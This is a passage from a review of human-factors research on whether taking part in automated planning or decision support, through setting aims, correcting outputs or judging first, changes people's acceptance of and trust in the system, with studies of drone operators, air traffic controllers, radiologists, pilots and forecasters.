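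Results from the single-aim group give some support to the idea that the schedules themselves changed. In the mission with changing orders, these participants found more targets than the other groups during the first five minutes, when the orders were to search and do little else, and their planner could be set to pursue only that aim. But three of the ten later destroyed a target while the orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. If the groups were equally prone to this mistake, all three offenders would come from the same group about 9% of the time, so this may be a coincidence. Clare and colleagues suggest that the single-aim version led to errors because it needed so much attention. Its users changed the aims 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times for people who could select several, and four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

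Some participants still felt that the planner was working against them. One who could select several aims wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". Another, who could select only one, could not understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed to be idle. Leaving them unassigned may have been justified, because the planner took account of constraints that participants had not learned about in their 45 minutes of training. According to Clare and colleagues, trust fell when a schedule looked illogical, regardless of its quality. Changing the weights can bring a schedule closer to an operator's aims without making it look sensible to the operator.

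The group with several aims may have had better awareness because choosing aims made its members think about what the mission required, rather than because the schedules fitted better. Participants in all three groups also found more targets and reclassified them more accurately when the orders kept changing, and Clare and colleagues suspect that the new orders served as reminders. If the benefit comes from thinking about the goals, operators might gain just as much from selecting aims on a form that never reaches the planner.

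### What counts as the best plan

Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several drones in advance. They knew the value and the risk of each target. They could spend up to 15 minutes on a plan, and the algorithm took only 20–30 seconds for each search. In some versions of the planner they could set the weights of five factors: total target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. Their instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise mission time.

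A version whose weights participants could not change produced the best plans, judged on value and time alone. Yet participants gave their highest rating to the version with the most control over the weights, and they trusted its solutions more. They later told Forest and colleagues that they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had considered more than value and time.

With six participants these findings are tentative, but they are less contradictory than they seem. If the fixed version scored plans mainly on value and time, its plans were almost certain to do better on those two criteria. Suppose plan X destroys targets worth 90 points in 30 minutes, with a 30% chance of losing a drone, and plan Y destroys targets worth 85 points in 32 minutes, with a 5% chance. X is better on both official criteria. But if 40 points are deducted for losing a drone, the expected loss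 is 12 points for X and 2 for Y, so Y scores 83 and X scores 78.

Whether participants chose worse plans therefore depends on whose aims count. A commander worried about losing drones would be glad that they had corrected the instructions, but one who had already allowed for the losses would want them to follow orders. Participants may also have set the weights clumsily and ended up with plans that were poor even by their own standards. Forest's results do not distinguish between these cases. Researchers could test this by asking people beforehand how they would trade risk against value, then scoring their plans on that basis. Scoring the plans on the weights set during planning would be circular, because the algorithm picks the plan that does best on those weights.

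Clare and colleagues avoided much of this disagreement by offering five aims directly related to how they measured performance. But this left participants little to add that the designers had left out. They could reprioritize these aims, whereas Forest's participants raised a concern about risk that their instructions had not mentioned. The drone experiment is therefore a weak test of the claim that operators make a plan fit better by supplying missing aims and knowledge.

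### Controllers who received their own solutions

If operators accept a solution because it matches their preferences, they should accept a matching solution even when they believe they had no part in it. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested this with air traffic controllers. They call the match strategic conformance, meaning how closely a machine's apparent way of solving problems resembles the operator's own. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment in detail.

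Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first worked through two-minute traffic scenarios by hand. In each scenario, two aircraft were heading for a conflict, meaning they would pass too close to each other, and the controller could turn them or change their speed. About three weeks later, the controllers returned to try what they believed was an automated aid. They saw the same traffic, but Hilburn's team had rotated the map and renamed the points where aircraft entered and left. Half of the aid's advice repeated that controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's solution, which was different but also safe. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

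The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also rated their agreement with their own solutions higher and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays. A feeling of having had a say cannot explain the difference in acceptance, because the controllers thought a machine had produced all the advice. They also had not tested the solutions by changing them, although a familiar solution may be quicker to check.

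This is probably the best evidence that fit matters on its own, but it has another possible explanation. A colleague's solution had to differ from the controller's own, so controllers with popular solutions were shown unpopular ones. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers resolve a conflict by turning one aircraft, and the other four by slowing the other aircraft. All 16 recognise that turning is better. They accept turning 80% of the time and slowing 45% of the time, regardless of which they chose themselves.

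| Source of the advice | Controllers advised to turn | Controllers advised to slow | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own earlier solution | 12 | 4 | 71% |
| A colleague's different solution | 4 | 12 | 54% |

The gap is about as large as the real one, though none of these controllers prefers their own way of working. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of every conflict in the experiment made some solutions arguably better than others. In a later analysis, most controllers chose the same general solution to conflicts of this kind. Some of the extra acceptance may therefore come from controllers recognising good solutions, which is closer to the view that people accept what they can judge.

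Hilburn, Westin and Borst later tested nine trainee controllers on a conflict between aircraft crossing at right angles, which has no obvious best solution. The trainees accepted their own solutions only slightly more often than other people's. The sample was small and trainees may not have settled preferences yet, but the result suggests that the effect of fit alone could be well below 18 percentage points.

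In the Shannon experiment, the amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as the match did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that controllers in busy scenarios may not have evaluated the advice fully. A controller short of time may be less particular about how a solution works as long as it is safe.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

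The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (25%) and 43% of their colleagues' solutions. If they would have rejected a quarter of all advice however well it matched what they wanted, the mismatch accounts for only about 18 of the 43 percentage points. This assumes that the replays still matched what the controllers wanted when they saw them again, which is doubtful.

One possible reason for the rejections is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict in the same way. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, had 14 Swedish controllers, including the nine trainees, solve the same disguised conflict four times. Ten kept at least one feature of their solution the same all four times, and the other four did so three times. But the researchers looked for several kinds of consistency,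 which made it easier to find one. Six controllers always acted on the same single aircraft, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin's later analysis confirmed that controllers were fairly consistent about the general approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not about the direction or size of a turn. An exact replay may therefore have had the right approach but details that the controller no longer liked.

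Controllers might also have disliked advice from a machine. In a further experiment, five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers described as coming either from another controller or from automation. In a questionnaire, the controllers slightly preferred the human adviser, but their acceptance of the advice did not reflect this preference. Five people are too few to rule out a bias against machines. Controllers may also dislike advice from anyone, and the instructions in the Shannon experiment gave them some encouragement to refuse it. Controllers in that experiment were told that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and that they should look for one they preferred.

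A trainee's apparent personal style of problem-solving may also be partly a response to the information on the screen. The trainees used two versions of a display that showed which headings were safe for an aircraft. The richer version also showed the safe speeds at a glance, and with it they changed speed more often, either alone or together with a turn. A solution they had produced with the simpler display was therefore less likely to match what they would choose with the richer one.

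If inconsistency explains most of the rejections, they are only weak evidence against the idea that people accept solutions that fit their aims. They suggest that past decisions are an unreliable guide to what an operator wants now. A planner that lets the operator set the weights today should then gain more acceptance than one that copies what they did three weeks ago. But people can also be inconsistent because they are indifferent. A controller who is willing to turn either aircraft has no reason to reject advice to turn one of them, so if indifference caused most of the inconsistency, the controllers should have accepted nearly all the replays. The rejections would then need another explanation, and an obvious candidate is that controllers want to make the decision themselves. An experiment could test this by having controllers rate solutions, then either letting them choose between two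 they had rated equally good or assigning them one.

Fit had less consistent effects in a follow-up that used machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed how 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden responded to three kinds of advice. Personal advice imitated the controller's own solutions, and group advice imitated the typical solutions of the controllers in the study. Optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with small detours, regardless of the controllers' preferences. Each simulation used the same two conflicts.

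The Swedish controllers agreed more with personal advice than with group advice in one conflict, and more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice in the other. But in one of the Italian conflicts, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice, and rated it as more similar to what they would have done than the advice based on their own solutions. The researchers had only six recordings of each conflict per controller, and most controllers had varied their solutions, so the personal advice may not have closely matched how each controller worked. People may also tend to believe they would have thought of a solution they like, so studies that ask whether a solution fits people's aims may measure little more than whether they like it.

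The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early, involved turns of around 15 degrees and aimed to keep aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden it came later and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles. Controllers whose usual separation margin was closer to the optimised one generally responded to the advice more favourably, although one comparison showed the opposite. When the screen showed the margin, controllers who preferred a different one tended to change the advice more. The researchers conclude that what counts as optimal depends partly on the user's preferences. They suggest letting controllers adjust the margin while the algorithm calculates the rest. This resembles the choice of aims in the drone simulator.

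Matching advice to individuals also has drawbacks. Controllers often work in pairs and hand over to one another frequently, so it helps if everyone solves conflicts in a similar way. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (Renkhoff, Ternus and Guleria, 2025) discusses the balance between personal advice and efficient operations. Westin also warns that a system that resembles its user can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. For example, a controller who habitually leaves too little room between aircraft might accept an aid that does the same.

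### Vending machines and ridesharing

Outside the laboratory, people often have knowledge that an algorithm lacks, but they also have more reasons to ignore its advice. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm*, reports a field experiment with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week, an algorithm recommended which products to put in each machine, then used the sales to improve its estimates. The workers had financial incentives to increase sales, but on average they were reluctant to follow the advice. They blamed the extra work, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2022).

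Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict how well new products would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. According to a later summary by HKUST (2023), this made workers only slightly more willing to follow the advice. The algorithm had increased revenue in simulations but did not in the field experiment, because workers mostly did not follow it.

The workers' predictions changed the recommendations, so they may have followed the advice more because it was closer to what they would have chosen. But they also knew that someone had asked for their opinion, which could have made them follow the advice more even if the recommendations had not changed. The Shannon controllers did not have this knowledge, so their results are easier to interpret. Kawaguchi's experiment could have separated the two explanations with one group of workers who made predictions that the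 algorithm did not use, and another whose views it inferred from their past choices without asking them.

The timing of the effect might also help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a worker predicts that a new tea will sell 30 bottles a week, and the algorithm gives this prediction as much weight as one week of sales. If the tea actually sells 20 bottles a week, the estimate falls to 25 after the first week, and after four weeks it is (30 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 22. The worker's prediction soon has little influence on the algorithm's advice. If workers follow the advice because it fits their views, their extra willingness to follow it should fade over the season, except where their predictions were right. If they follow it because they had a say, that willingness could last longer.

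HKUST reports that high-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the original advice, but more likely to follow it once the algorithm used their predictions. One would expect this if fit matters, since the best workers probably know most about their machines and lose most when an algorithm ignores that knowledge. They may also take more pride in their judgement and care more about whether anyone asks for it. Using the predictions had less effect where sales were volatile. Workers there were already more willing to follow the algorithm, perhaps because they had less confidence in their own forecasts.

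The workers' complaints about extra work show that a solution has to suit more than the aims in the formula. Workers who adopted the algorithm's advice avoided using it on the busiest machines. A recommendation that would increase sales may still be unwelcome if it means restocking half a machine in the middle of a long round. The algorithm was designed to increase revenue, and sales predictions did not measure how much effort a change was worth. Letting workers set a weight for effort might have brought the advice closer to what they wanted than asking them about the sales of new drinks.

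*Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* examined a system that recommended where drivers should go, and found that drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place and time or with other drivers' actions. The drivers took no part in producing the recommendations, so this is further evidence that a mismatch can reduce acceptance on its own. But the mismatch may not be one of aims, because a driver who has waited an hour for a passenger at a recommended corner wants what the algorithm is supposed to provide but has reason to doubt that it will.

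## The view that taking part makes people more critical

Operators who work on a schedule may be less willing to accept it than operators who are given a finished one. Correcting an automated planner's mistakes draws attention to them, so an operator who has just put three missing targets back into a schedule may remember the planner as worse than it is and trust it less in general. Operators who have already made their own plan may also defend it, which would mainly make them less willing to accept proposals that differ from it. If either effect is common, only some forms of taking part increase acceptance.

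### Correcting a face detector

The best-known evidence that correction lowers trust comes from *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). The researchers drew boxes around faces in 90 photographs and showed them to 153 people as the output of a system meant to box every human face. They put mistakes in 18 of the photographs, such as a box around an object or a face with no box.

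All 153 participants marked each photograph as right or wrong, and 78 of them also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told these 78 that the system would learn from their corrections, and a 45-second pause after each round of 30 photographs supposedly gave it time to do so. The other 75 learned only that their answers would go to the researchers. In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

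Studies of human teams had found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their input and less if the leader ignores it. Honeycutt and colleagues therefore expected correction to raise trust when the system improved and lower it otherwise. Instead, people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved, with no significant difference between the two cases. Correction accounted for 4.9% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in how people misjudged the system's accuracy. Trust differed between the groups by a little under half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who made no corrections would have about a 63% chance of trusting the system more than a randomly chosen person who made corrections.

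Honeycutt and colleagues favour memory as the explanation. If a participant takes 3 seconds to approve a photograph and 15 seconds to fix one, fixing 18 photographs takes 270 seconds and approving the other 72 takes 216. The participant therefore spends 56% of the time on the 20% of photographs that are wrong, while someone who only marks photographs right or wrong spends 20% of the time on the wrong ones. Participants may also have found the corrections tedious and blamed the system for the work. They learned nothing extra about its accuracy, because both groups checked every photograph.

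The 2020 experiment could not show whether making corrections lowered trust, because the people who made them were also the only ones who expected the system to learn. A person who believes that a system is learning may be more disappointed by its next mistake. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of correcting the system from the effect of expecting it to learn, in an experiment with 107 people. Some participants corrected the boxes and others only marked photographs right or wrong, and half of each group believed that the system was learning from them. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

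Participants' beliefs about learning made no significant difference to any measure. Correction made no significant difference to trust, although Honeycutt and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in tasks with an objectively correct answer. The difference in perceived accuracy was nearly as large as in 2020, but with fewer people it narrowly missed significance. People who corrected boxes did rate the system as having changed more for the worse over the three rounds, and correction accounted for 3.7% of the variation in that rating.

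With 107 people, the new experiment had about a one-in-three chance of missing a loss of trust as large as the one found in 2020, so its result doesn't refute the earlier one. It also isn't an independent replication, because two of the four groups consisted of participants from the 2020 experiment. That earlier experiment is still the main evidence that correction lowers trust.

### Correcting errors and expressing preferences

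Honeycutt and colleagues suspected that correction lowers trust when there is only one right answer, as there is for the position of a face, so they ran two more experiments with a task that was partly a matter of opinion. A simple statistical program decided whether passages came from a history textbook or a computer science textbook, and highlighted the five words that had most influenced each decision. The researchers had tampered with the program so that words such as "hardware" counted as evidence of history. It classified 80% of the passages correctly.

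One group of participants only reviewed the results. A second group corrected the classification and rated how relevant the five words were, and a third did the same but also chose and ranked five words of their own. One experiment had 144 online workers, and the other, which varied the order of the passages, had 94 computing students.

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the groups in trust or perceived accuracy. The kind of feedback accounted for about 1% of the variation in trust among the online workers and 3% among the students. A loss as large as the one in 2020 could still have gone undetected, since there is about a one-in-three chance that two experiments of this size would both miss it.

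People's impressions over time differed more clearly between the two tasks. Both systems' accuracy stayed constant, but participants thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier better, whether or not they had corrected anything. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that a face detector's box around a lamp is plainly wrong, so each such mistake adds to people's distrust. A doubtful choice of words is open to argument, and people may gradually adapt their own idea of a good answer to the system's.

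They use the same distinction to explain why correcting the system reduced trust in one task but not in the other. Someone who redraws a box is correcting a failure, while someone who chooses different words is bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking. For the drone operator, restoring a target that the planner missed would be the first kind of correction, and giving more weight to fuel would be the second. The same action can be of either kind. An operator who drags a task into the schedule may think the planner made a mistake, or may want something it could not have accounted for.

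The distinction between plain errors and matters of opinion is plausible, but these experiments test it only weakly. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks also differed in other ways. The text classifier showed the words behind its decisions, while the face detector gave no reasons. The text task also included errors with only one right answer, because every passage came from one of two textbooks. Participants who corrected these classifications did not trust the system significantly less than those who only reviewed them. Correcting a classification took much less work than redrawing a box, so the effort of correction may matter more than whether the error is a matter of opinion. Researchers could check this by having people fix the same plain errors with either one click or ten.

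Participants who expressed preferences did not trust the system significantly more, either. The text experiments therefore suggest that this kind of contribution may avoid a loss of trust, but not that it increases trust. It is also uncertain how far these results apply to current AI models, since the researchers invented the face detector's output and the text classifier only weighed individual words. Many errors in a language model's answers are harder to spot than a missing box around a face, so the text task may be the closer comparison.

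None of these experiments measured acceptance. A participant who has moved a box to the right place presumably accepts the corrected photograph, whatever they now think of the system. Likewise, operators could trust the planner less and still approve more of the schedules they have repaired.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer before they see a machine's is a different kind of involvement, because it gives them a rival solution rather than a part in producing the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI that flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven saw the flags from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the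 flags, and could then revise them.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags reported 65% of the flagged findings, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags from the start. The difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level that Fogliato and colleagues chose. Those who answered first later revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. They also called the AI useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

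The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, and the change in reporting at that threshold gives another estimate of the flags' influence. The probability of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, and by 11 points among those who answered before seeing them. The second group changed so few answers that the flags can't have caused most of its jump, so the 13-point difference is probably a better estimate of their influence than the full 24 points.

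Lower acceptance indicates better criticism only if people reject mainly the AI's wrong answers. For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% in the other group. When the AI was right, those who answered first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% in the other group. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they look more like a general reluctance to change an answer than a better ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

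The radiologists who answered first also seemed to doubt themselves less. When they reported something that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for those who had seen the flags from the start. Some may simply have disliked going back over finished work. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their decisions, compared with 4.2 in the other group, although both groups spent about the same time on each X-ray.

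Whether radiologists answered before seeing the AI's answer made little difference for the most serious findings. They reported 65% of flagged findings that needed immediate care if they had answered first and 67% if they had not. For less serious findings, the figures were 65% and 76%. An expert who examines an image carefully may form a judgement before looking at the AI's answer, whether or not the software prompts for one.

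A first judgement gave people much less protection against bad advice in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). The experiments tested whether people would follow an automated system less if they had to judge for themselves first. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment first and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

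In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also assessed each defendant, and its assessment of the third contradicted the statements. About half the participants judged each defendant and then saw the AI's assessment, which they had to confirm or change. The others did these steps in the opposite order. The table shows their answers for the third defendant, where the AI was wrong.

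| Answer when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the step without the AI's assessment | 66% | 37% |
| Correct, when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |
| Medium, when confirming or changing it | 43% | 46% |
| The AI's wrong answer, when confirming or changing it | 14% | 20% |

People who judged first did much better on their own, because the AI's wrong assessment had not yet misled them. But when they saw it, at least 17 of the 49 who had been right abandoned their answer. Most of them settled on "medium", halfway between the evidence and the AI's advice, and few adopted the AI's view outright. Of those who judged first, 14% followed the AI, compared with 20% of the others, but this difference was too small to be reliable. The true effect of judging first could be anything from an 18-point fall to a 6-point rise.

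The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, in three of which the AI was wrong. Participants now gave their own judgement of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI was wrong, those who judged first gave an average of 18, and those who had already seen the AI's assessment gave 28. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But 21% of those who judged first followed the AI's wrong advice at least once, as did 24% of the others. The two groups were also almost equally likely to be right in all three cases when the AI's assessment was on the screen (31% and 30%).

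The radiologists kept nearly all their first answers, while many of Agudo's participants gave theirs up. Expertise and screen design may each explain part of this difference. A radiologist's diagnosis stood unless they changed it, whereas Agudo's participants had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, even if they had just recorded a different judgement. Operators who plan first may therefore be more likely to keep their own plan if the software treats it as the default.

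This also affects how researchers measure acceptance. The weight of advice requires participants to give their own estimate before they see any advice. If answering first makes people less willing to change their answer, such experiments will underestimate how far they would follow the same advice in a system that shows it immediately. The size of this bias probably depends on the task, given the difference between the radiologists and Agudo's participants.

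### Prompts that force a first judgement

Some designers want operators to resist bad advice, so they use prompts to make them think before accepting any. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such prompts with two ordinary displays that showed an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With one prompt, people decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their decision. With another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and with the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

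The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, people who had a prompt followed its suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those with an ordinary display. People with a prompt picked the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for those with the ordinary display. People with no AI picked it 49% of the time, so the prompts removed only part of the harm done by bad suggestions.

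Over all the meals, however, people identified the ingredient about equally often with the prompts (57%) and without them (56%). The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so a 19-point gain in those cases would by itself have raised the overall figure by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1, which implies that people with prompts did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. This is a rough estimate because the published figures are adjusted averages, but it suggests that the prompts made people reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones.

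These results do not show that a first judgement in particular makes people resist advice, because time to think may be enough. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three prompts together and found no significant differences between them, and two of the three did not require people to commit to an answer. Trust was slightly lower with the prompts (3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.91 without), but not significantly. The difference was significant among participants who said they enjoyed mentally demanding work (3.56 with the prompts, compared with 3.89 without).

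### Pilots who planned their own routes

The task in an older study was closer to the drone operator's job because participants made plans. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots reroute a flight around bad weather. Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had the same tools, but the computer suggested a route as soon as each case began.

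In the first case, the computer's route passed north of a line of storms. All but one of the pilots in each group that could receive a suggestion chose that route, compared with two of the ten who only sketched. Six of those ten stayed further from the storms. Layton and colleagues attributed this to how the sketchers had to work. The sketchers zoomed in on the map to choose the next point on the route and saw how close the direct path came to the storms, and some then asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map and saw nothing to worry about.

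The third case was designed so that the computer would give bad advice. It treated the forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe storms in Texas that could easily have merged.

| How the pilots planned | Chose the poor route |
|---|---|
| Sketched their own route | 1 of 10 |
| Could set limits and ask for a route | 3 of 10 |
| Received a suggestion automatically | 4 of 10 |

The order fits the view that planning makes people more critical, but a gap at least as large as the one between the first and last groups would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The sketchers also seldom arrived at the computer's route, but they never saw its suggestion, so they can't have rejected it. Nine of the ten pilots who received the suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of the sketchers, so they didn't accept it blindly. Some of them then rejected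 the western route because of turbulence on its last third, and fell back on the computer's route without examining it in the same way.

Planning also made pilots miss things. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketcher went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than necessary. This sketcher had picked one point after another without comparing whole routes, and afterwards said the western route was clearly better. Layton and colleagues warn that keeping people involved does not guarantee that they will explore more or choose acceptable plans.

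Pilots who could set limits were able to influence the computer's route before it existed. Even so, they accepted it in the first case as often as pilots who had received one automatically, and nearly as many of them chose the poor route in the third case. Setting limits did not make them look closely at the result, although sketching did, at least where the route passed near bad weather. Being involved may therefore not be enough to make pilots more critical, and the effect may depend on what the work requires them to look at.

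### What the other views can answer

People who think that having a say increases acceptance can point out that Honeycutt's participants had to make corrections, whereas adjusting a forecast is optional. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that optional feedback might have a different effect. Supporters of this view would find it harder to explain why participants who believed the system was learning from them trusted it no more than those who did not believe this. These participants may not have felt they had much influence, since on average they rated their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at only 4.7 out of 7. But in the 2020 study, making corrections did not raise trust even among people who saw the system improve.

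If taking part helps because it lets people judge the solution better, we should not expect correcting boxes to help, because it gave no new information about the system's accuracy. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, each change to the electricians' schedules produced a new total distance. Layton's pilots did learn something by sketching, and mostly became more cautious about uncertain weather. That result supports the idea that taking part improves judgement as much as the view that it makes people more critical, because people who judge better also reject more bad solutions.

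In most of these studies, the machine's solutions did not change in response to what people did, so a closer match between the solution and the operator's aims can't explain the results. Corrections had no effect on the face detector, and the AI flagged the same findings whatever the radiologists had written. Answering first may even make a match harder to achieve. Radiologists may find several readings of an X-ray acceptable before they commit to one, but afterwards the AI's reading has to agree with that one.

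The flight-planning study is the exception, because the limits pilots set could change the computer's route. In the third case, the computer proposed the poor route between the storms if pilots ruled out all turbulence and rain, and the western route if they allowed light turbulence and rain. But in the first case, pilots who could set limits chose the computer's route no more often than pilots who received it automatically, perhaps because that route already suited nearly everyone in both groups.

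Much of the disagreement therefore comes from treating different activities as the same. The table compares these activities and includes, for contrast, Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on adjustable forecasts.

| What the person does | When | Effect on trust or acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Sets limits for the computer's search (Layton and colleagues) | Before the solution | Little different from receiving a finished suggestion |
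| Gives their own answer (Fogliato and colleagues; Agudo and colleagues) | Before seeing the advice | Acceptance somewhat lower among radiologists; no clear effect on following wrong advice about defendants |
| Adjusts a forecast (Dietvorst and colleagues) | After the forecast, though most people chose the model beforehand | Acceptance higher |
| Corrects plain errors (Honeycutt and colleagues) | After the output | Trust lower in 2020, with no significant loss in 2026 |
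| Changes words that are partly a matter of opinion (Honeycutt and colleagues) | After the output | No significant change in trust |

Commitment to an earlier decision could raise or lower acceptance of an automated solution. Staw's business students put more money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, and the radiologists kept their own diagnoses when the AI disagreed. In both cases people stood by what they had already decided. Operators who have made a first plan should therefore be less likely to accept the automated planner's solution if it is unrelated to their plan, but might be more likely to accept it if it visibly builds on their plan.

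This is still an open question for schedules that an operator begins and a planner completes. An experiment could have every operator draft a schedule, then offer all of them proposals of equal quality. The planner would start from the operator's draft for half of them and from scratch for the other half. Only some operators in each half would learn which method the planner had used. If acceptance rose only when operators knew that the planner had used their draft, the cause would be commitment or having had a say. If it rose just as much when they did not know, the likely cause would be that the proposal was closer to what they wanted.

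## Whether the extra acceptance improves decisions

When operators who take part accept more schedules, their decisions improve only if those schedules are better than what the operators would have done otherwise, or if the operators repair the bad ones. Acceptance can rise while accuracy falls, as happened in a Swiss experiment.

### More use of the algorithm, slightly worse predictions

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people predict American high-school students' percentile scores in maths, a task that Dietvorst and colleagues had used. Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to receive a statistical model's estimates or another person's. They knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average, and the researchers had selected estimates that never differed by more than 2 percentiles. Of the participants, 108 had to submit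 the estimate they received, while the other 184 could change it by any amount.

People who could not change the estimates chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and people who could change them chose it 7 percentage points more often. Those who could change them were also more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but those predictions were slightly less accurate.

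| Comparison | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without and with the power to adjust | 17.4 and 18.0 percentiles | Yes (p = 0.04) |
| Average error after a human and an algorithmic estimate, among people who could adjust | 17.7 and 18.3 percentiles | No |
| Share of estimates changed, when the error was smaller and when it was large | 64% and 60% | Yes (p = 0.02) |
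| Average size of a change, when the error was smaller and when it was large | 11.3 and 9.6 percentiles | Yes (p < 0.001) |

A large error here is at least 26 percentiles, which covers the worst quarter of the estimates. People therefore corrected the worst estimates least, whether the algorithm or a person made them. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

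However, participants had little chance of recognising the model's large errors. They saw the same nine facts as the model, and nobody told them how any student had done. If a student with a weak profile did very well, the model and the participants would both have guessed too low. That would explain why people did not correct large errors more than small ones, but not why they corrected them less. Everyone judged the same 20 students, so the quarter with the largest errors was only about five students, and some other feature of those five could account for the difference of 4 percentage points. For example, participants tended to leave very high and very low estimates alone, so they would have corrected these five less if the model's estimates for them were extreme.

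The design also ruled out any benefit from wider use of the algorithm, because people who turned it down received a human estimate that was just as good. Only adjustments could change accuracy, and they lowered it by 0.6 percentiles on average. If the human estimates had been about 9 percentiles worse than the algorithm's, the 7-point rise in its use would have made up for this loss (0.07 × 9 = 0.63). With the 24-point rise that Dietvorst and colleagues found online, a gap of 2.5 percentiles would have been enough.

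### Wider use against worse predictions

In the bicycle-rental experiment by Bohlen and colleagues, people who rejected the model had to forecast alone, so wider use could improve accuracy. Those who had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or reject the model were off by 128.3 bicycles on average. Those who could adjust the predictions by up to 50 were off by 109.5. A third group, who all received the predictions and could change them freely, were off by 100.0. Both groups that could adjust the predictions were significantly more accurate than the group that could not, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

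A rough calculation can separate the effect of wider use from the effect of the adjustments themselves. In each of the first two groups, the average error combines the people who used the model with those who did not:

average error = (share who used the model × their error) + (share who did not × their error)

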